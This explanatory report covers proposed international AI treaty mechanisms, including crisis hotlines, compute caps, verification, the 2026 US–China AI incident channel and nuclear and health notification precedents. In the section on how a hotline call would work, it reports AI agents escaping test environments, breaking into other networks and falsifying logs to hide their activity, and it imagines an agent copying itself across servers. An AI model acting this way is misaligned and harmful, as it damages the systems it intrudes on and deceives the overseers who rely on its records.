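# Proposed international AI treaty mechanisms: crisis response, safety observation, incident classification, compute limits and verification

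## What the five proposed mechanisms are and how treaties bind states

International AI treaty mechanisms are arrangements through which governments would jointly manage the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups, politicians and governments have proposed many of them, mostly for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There are five kinds of proposal: communication channels and agreements for crises, bodies that observe the technology, standards for classifying incidents, limits on the computing power used to train a model, and ways to verify that states keep their commitments.

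### Five mechanisms and the failures they address

A crisis channel is a standing line of communication between governments, with an agreed procedure for using it when an AI system does damage across a border. It is meant to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing in one country escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in another. The second country's government sees an intrusion from a rival's territory and may have only hours to judge whether someone ordered it.

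Observation bodies, such as scientific panels and observatories, would gather evidence on what AI systems can do and what developers are preparing. Without them, governments have to learn what is being built from company announcements and from intelligence they cannot share with one another.

Incident classification would give governments a common scale for judging how serious an AI incident is. Without one, a ministry might record as a software fault what its counterpart abroad treats as an emergency. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though several rules also count near misses and loss of control. A classification standard sets escalation criteria, which determine when an incident moves from national handling to international coordination. It often comes with a notification duty, an obligation to tell other states or an international body about an incident within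 a set time.

Compute limits would forbid training models above a certain size or require a licence for it. They are meant to address the worry that developers and states are building too fast because each expects to fall behind if it slows down alone.

Verification covers the ways states check on each other, from satellite images and customs records to inspectors inside data centres. It is aimed at cheating, but it also has to deal with false suspicions of cheating, which can wreck an agreement even when every state is complying.

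Other divisions are possible. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who later proposed their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty, sorted the literature in *International Agreements on AI Safety* by the risk thresholds that proposals set, the duties that apply above them, the legal type of agreement, and five supporting processes: building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. Their scheme has no heading for crisis communication, and they treat incident reporting mainly as a way to build the record of harm that might make a treaty politically possible. This is probably because most of the proposals they reviewed try to prevent the training of a dangerous model, whereas a hotline is for use after prevention has failed.

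The mechanisms depend on one another. A hotline needs a definition of an incident, or the officials on duty will not know when to use it and every call will become a political decision. Somebody must then establish what happened in order to apply the definition, which could be an observation body or the AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that evaluate advanced models. A compute cap needs verification, since a state that keeps to the cap gives up something valuable and will want proof that its rivals have done the same. Verification also needs something like a cap, because inspectors can check a number much more easily than a promise to be careful. Somebody also has to monitor the technology and propose new limits, because as training methods improve, a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train.

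The mechanisms do not depend on one another equally, though. Two governments could open a crisis channel with only a rough working definition of an incident and no agreed limits, since both gain from each call that prevents a mistake. A compute cap without verification would constrain only the states that chose to comply. This is largely why a hotline can start as an informal arrangement, while most people who propose compute caps want a treaty.

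### How a treaty comes to bind

States set out the law of treaties in a treaty they adopted in 1969, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound by it and the treaty is in force. Consent can come years before entry into force. The United Kingdom ratified the Vienna Convention in June 1971, but the Convention did not enter into force until January 1980.

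Negotiators first agree on a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. In other negotiations, every participating state has to agree. Representatives then sign the treaty. For routine matters between two states, the signature can be enough, but for more important matters it is usually subject to ratification, the later act by which a state confirms its consent to the others. The interval gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the necessary legislation, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. An AI treaty would depend heavily on that legislation, because the treaty would bind states, but companies train most frontier models.

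A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. How much this would restrain a signatory of a compute cap is debatable. An enormous training run before ratification might well count as defeating the treaty's purpose, but inspectors would not yet have the right to check for one. States can reduce this problem by agreeing to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally.

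A treaty's text normally sets when it enters into force. If it doesn't, all the negotiating states must consent first. Multilateral treaties commonly require a set number of ratifications, and some require that states of a certain category be among them. Such a clause would be useful in an AI treaty because a compute cap would change very little if none of the states bound by it had a frontier AI developer.

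Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without that state's consent, so it does not cover a data centre on a non-party's territory, however many other states have joined. A party can also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for itself, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government might try to use a reservation to exempt its military computing sites.

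A party may leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, the Vienna Convention gives no general right to withdraw. The departing state must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and then give at least twelve months' notice. The notice period matters a good deal for a compute cap, because a party with a large cluster ready could start a forbidden run the day its notice expires.

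If one state materially breaches a treaty between two states, the other can suspend or end it. In a multilateral treaty, the remaining parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. These remedies release the injured states from their own duties but do not undo the breach. For example, a model trained in violation of a compute cap would still exist. States also have to detect a breach before they can use these remedies.

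### Declarations, accords and framework conventions

A document's name is a weak guide to whether it legally binds states. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states use "treaty", "convention", "agreement" and "accord" without fixed meanings, and a document's status depends on whether they intended to create legal rights and duties. With a political declaration they usually did not. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty in the full sense, so one has to look at the intention each time.

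A voluntary accord is also a promise without legal force, and companies can sign it alongside governments. It needs no ratification and can take effect the day it is signed. A signatory can drop it just as quickly, losing only reputation and goodwill.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general objectives and a procedure, and leaves specific duties to later protocols. For example, states concluded a convention on protecting the ozone layer in 1985, then adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to deal with the substances that deplete it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is also a framework convention. This approach is attractive for frontier AI because governments could commit to an aim before anyone knows how to measure compliance with it. However, the protocols may never be agreed, so Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, advise listing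 them at the outset with a timeline for negotiating each.

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue treaties. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, most researchers who want compute thresholds want treaties to enforce them. Others think ratification is infeasible in the short to medium term and would instead strengthen the existing patchwork of declarations, standards and codes of conduct.

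### Training compute and the reasons for regulating it

Compute is short for computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed rather than the total work done. Researchers have not settled whether the count should cover only pre-training, the initial phase of learning from data, or also include later refinement and even running the model.

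A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster (a group of chips that work as one system), above which a rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from $10^{21}$ FLOP, in the lowest treaty proposal, to $10^{26}$ FLOP, in a Biden administration reporting rule. Some proposals set one threshold, with safety requirements above it. Others reserve larger training runs for a joint international laboratory, and a few would prohibit the largest runs.

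Clusters contain different chips, so comparing them requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in late 2022. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate in 8-bit operations per second. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese firm Cambricon that peaks at 512 trillion such operations per second, as 0.26 of an H100. This implies a peak rate of roughly 2,000 trillion, or $2 \times 10^{15}$, for the H100.

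Time connects the size of a cluster to the size of a training run:

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of chips, $r$ the peak rate of each chip, $u$ the fraction of that peak the chips reach, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. Under the unrealistic assumption that $u = 1$, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass $10^{21}$ FLOP in 50 seconds and $10^{26}$ FLOP in about 58 days. Real runs take longer, because chips do not sustain their peak and much training uses number formats in which they are slower. Because of this relationship between hardware and compute, a check on hardware can support a limit on training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that someone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it is capable of a given run.

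They argue for regulating compute by comparing it with the other things a developer needs. Data and algorithms are files that people can copy and share. Researchers' skill is hard to quantify, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Chips are physical objects that regulators can count and sellers can refuse to deliver, and frontier training requires thousands of them together in a large data centre that uses a lot of power.

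They are also expensive. Nvidia's chief executive has said that 4 million chips of the H100's generation brought in $100 billion in revenue, or about $25,000 each. At that price, the 10,000 chips in the example above would cost about $250 million, excluding buildings and cables. Few firms make these chips. According to market figures from 2020 to 2024 given by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced.

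Ownership is also concentrated, though less than it first appears. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so one government's law could reach most of it. But the remaining 29 percent amounts to between four and six million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then and that perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI calculates that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

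A regulator could instead wait until models are finished and regulate their use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be necessary but think them inadequate against the gravest risks, because a trained model can be stolen and needs comparatively little hardware to run. They compare compute controls with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. They also acknowledge that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of a given capability, that some narrow models are dangerous at small scale, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Monitoring can also expose private or commercially sensitive information, and control over compute can concentrate power in whoever exercises it.

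No one outside the industry has counted the chips exactly. Most sellers do not disclose their sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue and prices. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips up to October 2025, while the company's chief executive had given a figure equivalent to 3 million. Part of the difference may come from assigning revenue to the wrong generation of chip. A gap of about 460,000 chips is reasonable for a market estimate, but it would be a serious error for a treaty because that is enough chips for 46 clusters of 10,000.

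## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The crisis channel is the only one of the five mechanisms that the United States and China have begun to set up. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to open a line of communication for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The published texts cover this in only a few sentences and leave out most of what would make the channel useful in an emergency.

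### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side objected strongly to American export controls on AI chips. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, while the technology and industry ministries only supported it. Beijing seems to have wanted the talks partly to steady the wider relationship.

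In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Prompt Packs (2026), an anonymous blog, overstates this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much larger promise. The 2024 statement would still allow a government to use AI to analyse early-warning data, as long as a human decides whether to launch.

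Official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. Donald Trump had visited Beijing that May and agreed with Xi to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower purpose, saying the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

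The incident channel grew out of trade talks. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that their teams had discussed AI alongside trade. They talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reported that, before the summit, the two sides were discussing a mechanism for telling each other about AI incidents that reach the level of national security. This is the closest any account of the negotiations comes to an escalation criterion, and neither government included it in the text it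 published a few days later.

### The American and Chinese texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments did not issue a joint statement on AI. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its list of outcomes. The Chinese text is a list of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

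| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
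| Channel | The two "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | The two "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two texts describe the channel in almost identical words, and both say it is still to be set up. The disagreement is over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial means it's fake", as he told reporters in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but this statement does not confirm that Xi had agreed to adopt the term.

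The difference in terms could matter a little in practice. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability, and the fact sheet applies the new term only to "the applicable emerging technologies". An American official could therefore read "SI incident" as covering only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official might read "AI incident" as including accidents with much simpler ones. But the White House uses the new term for AI in general, and two technical teams could quickly agree on what counts by listing examples.

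The word "incident" is harder, since neither text defines it. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The texts also do not name the office that answers at each end. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry is an odd place for a technical duty desk. If China gives the line to the diplomats who led the 2024 talks, they will have to consult an engineer before they can say anything useful about a runaway agent.

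The texts also do not specify what a caller must disclose or how soon. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Neither text creates a clear duty to notify, so a government that stayed silent about an incident would not obviously break a promise. The two parallel announcements have no signatures or terms for withdrawal, so they look like a political commitment and are probably not a treaty.

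### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

In early November Bessent described a wider agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Straits Times preview. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier mentioned protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

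Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not if a person had ordered the operation as a whole.

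The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a general aim for AI that includes no rule about military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The arrangement covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is mainly one minister's television interview. Neither Bessent's remarks as reported in the Straits Times nor Xi's in Rediff mention progress on the incident channel.

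### How a call would work

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and the agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Something similar happened in 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian health data portal.

Someone first has to notice the intrusion. The company might find it in its own records, or the Chinese supplier might see it first and know only that it came from the United States. The company's records may also be wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, the American state broadcaster.

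The company then has to tell Washington. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a company's lawyers may prefer to finish an internal investigation before informing anyone, and the government may not know in the meantime that there is an incident to report.

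Next, American officials decide whether to call. Triolo expects the two governments to agree on a threshold for calling, and thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, the Americans would call as soon as they confirmed the intrusion, but under Chan's they might wait until the power failed, by which time Chinese officials would already be asking who had attacked their country.

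The officials also have to confirm that the intrusion was not a secret operation by one of their own agencies, and then choose what to disclose. Saying only that an accident has occurred gives the Chinese supplier no useful information. Network addresses, times and the method of entry would help it remove the agent, but they could also reveal a weakness that American companies share.

Finally, the Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe the call. A government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to ring up and describe it as an accident. Let $A$ stand for an accident, $D$ for a deliberate attack and $m$ for the message. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the receiver should assign after hearing it:

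$$\frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(D \mid m)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid D)}$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect a government to call in 80 percent of accidents, and an attacker to make the same call as a cover story in 40 percent of attacks. The call then raises the probability of an accident from 50 to about 67 percent, which would do little to reassure someone deciding whether to retaliate. Now suppose the caller also hands over everything needed to expel the agent, which an attacker would do only 5 percent of the time because it would ruin the operation. The probability of an accident rises to about 94 percent.

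A message is more persuasive the more a liar would lose by sending it. Calling before the victim has noticed anything also helps, for the same reason. An agreed form should ask every time for details that a liar would be reluctant to give. This would be better than letting the caller improvise, because the receiver could then draw conclusions from a missing answer.

The Americans could honestly promise that the intrusion is over and be wrong, because the developer may have misled Washington or a second copy of the agent may still be running on a rented server. The two technical teams would therefore have to stay in contact until both could confirm that it had stopped. Technical staff would not be enough for every incident. Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

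### Earlier hotlines and military channels

Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline was a teletype link rather than a telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate and consult, and they left a record. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used the line to tell Moscow that it was sending aircraft to investigate.

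An AI channel would serve the same purpose, but the American president commanded those aircraft, and Soviet forces could watch where they flew. In an AI incident, the calling government may have no control over the agent and may know less about it than a private company does. The other government cannot watch the agent the way Soviet forces watched the aircraft. This is a reason to put technical staff on the line, as Triolo suggests, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutes.

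Military channels between the United States and China have a different weakness, which is that they can stop working when tensions rise. The two countries signed an agreement in 1998 under which their militaries meet to reduce the risk of accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. During those twenty months or so, the danger of a collision near Taiwan had, if anything, grown. Emergency calls have failed too. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart.

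Relations between the two militaries were better in late 2026. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that they held maritime talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. According to Xinhua's September text, the militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

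The AI Dialogue probably runs the same risk of suspension as the maritime talks. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the 2024 AI talks as a pillar of the relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, and it suspended climate talks as well in August 2022. A duty desk that exchanges test messages every day might be easier to keep open through a quarrel than a meeting that officials have to fly abroad for. That would be a reason to set up the incident channel separately, so that cancelling the dialogue does not close it.

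### Proposals in Congress

US Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California proposed a bill in September that would go well beyond the summit texts. The news agency IANS reported on 23 September that the bill would set up a government hotline with China and direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards covering model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and the verification of compliance. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, to bring experts together on common tests, and would require monthly updates to Congress.

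The bill would remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. Participants could not share proprietary information, sensitive cybersecurity information or anything that would help with distillation, which means using a large model's capabilities to build a smaller one. These limits are understandable, but if they also applied to the hotline, callers could not share the details that make a report of an intrusion believable. An exception for emergencies would solve this.

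Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October. It calls for a secure channel to Beijing, modeled on the Moscow hotline, for use when a major malfunction or loss of control threatens either country's security. According to IANS, it also calls for enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release, and developers to report serious failures. The last measure would supply the domestic reporting that Triolo considers necessary. When IANS reported on the two plans, Liccardo and Kiley's bill still needed the approval of both chambers, and Cantwell's framework needed legislation or executive action to take effect.

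### What the channel can achieve

None of the specialists VOA interviewed expects the channel to lead soon to limits on AI development. Chan told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is freer to approve talks because he is confident that the United States leads in AI. The same confidence limits what Trump will offer. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media say instead that Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

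Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is the most cautious. He said September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. He still sees some value in dialogue as a way for each government to understand the risks and build confidence. Sisson doesn't expect a breakthrough either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

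McGuire's pessimism applies most strongly to agreements that would make one side give up its position in the race. A notification system would require a much smaller concession, because a government can report a runaway agent without revealing how its developers trained the model. The main obstacle is secrecy about the incidents themselves. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information. The experts told VOA that an exchange about past incidents would be a reasonable first result. It would let both governments test these protections on cases that are no longer urgent.

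## A crisis agreement drafted before the crisis

A hotline gives officials someone to call, but it does not settle what each government must disclose or do. Governments could draft those rules in advance and have them ready when a disaster makes them willing to sign. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends this and lists what else governments should prepare.

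### Why a disaster might succeed where summits have failed

Wilkinson and colleagues think experts have foreseen the main dangers of AI well enough, but political incentives prevent agreement. In their account, the United States sees no reason to accept a treaty that constrains companies it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers produced in training that make a model work. Countries without frontier developers care more about getting the technology than restraining it. Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues reckon is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

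A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event, one rare, visible and harmful enough for officials to overcome those who normally block a decision. The opportunity is brief because attention fades and opponents regroup, so governments without a draft agreement may spend it arguing over definitions.

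The paper compares three crises. In 2008 banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries that already had emergency powers responded together. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for an international response. COVID-19 was far worse than either and still produced few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if the harm is undeniable, it affects all the major powers alike, people trust the technical experts in the field, and a coordinating institution already exists.

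Three cases are limited evidence, and WannaCry is a weak one. The paper credits it with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, but UN experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015. Countries can also take some steps without a catastrophe. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel six months after the paper came out, although that was also two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the channel commits them to very little.

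### Ready-made treaties and a crisis role for safety institutes

Wilkinson and colleagues' main recommendation is an "off-the-shelf" treaty, which negotiators draft in calm conditions and leave dormant. The idea comes partly from the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before states agreed to the protocol's Kigali Amendment in 2016.

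Under the proposal, a crisis treaty drafted in advance would have a fixed core that sets out the main obligations, the vocabulary and an outline of how states will handle compliance. Separate modules would let governments choose the provisions that fit the crisis they face. A module for an attack with an AI-designed pathogen might cover threat reporting and laboratories, for example, while one for a financial crash would need bank supervisors. The treaty would use existing enforcement bodies where possible, and some of those bodies could prepare without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI.

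States could leave the hardest questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they decide to bring the treaty into force. This makes a draft easier to write, but negotiators then have to settle those questions in the weeks when they have the least time. A dormant treaty would probably save the most time on definitions and procedures, and much less on provisions that take power away from a state.

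The paper also proposes turning AI safety institutes from testers and advisers into public authorities with formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Their international network could host rapid-response teams that cross borders to diagnose a threat and help contain it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting with allies that already share intelligence. That is practical, but China would have little reason to admit a team of American allies or accept its account of who was to blame. Wilkinson and colleagues look to countries such as Singapore and Switzerland for neutral venues, and one of these might be a better base for any team that has to work on both sides.

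Each government would hold domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and activate international channels.

### What Chernobyl produced

Wilkinson and colleagues mention the Chernobyl disaster several times but examine it less closely than their three cases. It is the best available test of their premise because it led to two treaties about emergencies. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union disclosed nothing for nearly three days while fallout spread across Europe. After four months of drafting, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted conventions on early notification and on assistance on 26 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The United States,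 the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states, which it received on the first day, and it entered into force on 27 October. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force on 26 February 1987, ten months after the explosion.

This speed supports the case for drafting early. The negotiators worked from reporting guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984, so they had a nearly ready-made text. The Soviet Union had helped write those guidelines but still kept quiet in April. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when a reporter asked what the new convention would have changed.

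Chernobyl fits the paper's other conditions less well. The harm was uneven and one country was plainly responsible, yet countries reached agreement within five months, probably because the conventions required little of their parties. Most delegations wanted to keep nuclear power and needed the public to trust it again, and neither convention required states to close reactors or limited what they could build. AI developers and their governments might sign a reporting accord after a disaster for similar reasons, but Chernobyl gives much less reason to expect them to accept a cap on training.

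The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers a state's own facilities and those of companies under its jurisdiction. The state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" of an accident's nature, time and place. This duty applies when the accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border or may cross one in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state then provides information on the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures, with updates as the emergency develops. Every party must keep a contact point available at all hours.

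The convention leaves much to the state's own judgement. The state decides whether the release could matter abroad. It must give notice "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It need supply only the data it has, can mark that data as confidential, and can opt out of binding dispute settlement. The head of the Soviet delegation said that his government had been slow because it had not understood the scale of the accident or expected contamination to spread abroad. An honest mistake of that kind would also delay notice under the convention.

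Several governments tried to lower the reporting threshold or include accidents with nuclear weapons, but the conference referred their proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The five nuclear-armed states separately promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. The gap left by the threshold still matters, as an incident in the autumn of 2017 showed. Monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Analysts traced it to the southern Urals, which Russia denied. Since the concentrations in Europe were too low to endanger health, a government could have argued that it had no duty to report. The OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, so the problem is more the wording than the membership.

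The assistance convention leaves states even more choice. A state in trouble does not have to ask for help, and a state that receives a request must answer promptly but may refuse. The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory. Under the text published by the Centre for International Law, the requesting state must protect the helpers' confidential information, give them immunity from arrest and legal proceedings, and shield them from most claims for damage, though it can opt out of the last two. Parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time.

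### The duty to report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the spread of disease, impose a more exact duty. Under the 2005 version, officials must answer four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread internationally, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox, whatever the answers. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

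This second route mattered on 31 December 2019, when WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked for information the next day, and on 3 January Chinese officials sent details of 44 patients. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but no genome was public until a team in Shanghai released one on 11 January. The authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people.

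WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China, but many governments did little until March. The deadline therefore achieved only a small part of the Regulations' purpose. Other countries learned early that an outbreak existed, but they had to wait for the facts that showed how dangerous it was, and many then failed to act on them. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the wider failure to WHO's lack of enforcement powers, the politics around expertise and the dispute over the virus's origin.

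### Clauses for an AI crisis accord

The precedents suggest most of what an AI accord would need. It should copy the nuclear rule that contact points be staffed at all hours, and add a named technical contact at each frontier developer. It should also cover companies under a state's jurisdiction wherever they rent their servers.

The accord might apply when a developer has lost control of a system, or when the system has entered a network abroad without permission. The trigger cannot depend on geography, as the nuclear convention's does, because an agent can copy itself onto servers in six countries within minutes. Like the nuclear convention, the accord could require reports of serious cases and invite voluntary reports of the rest.

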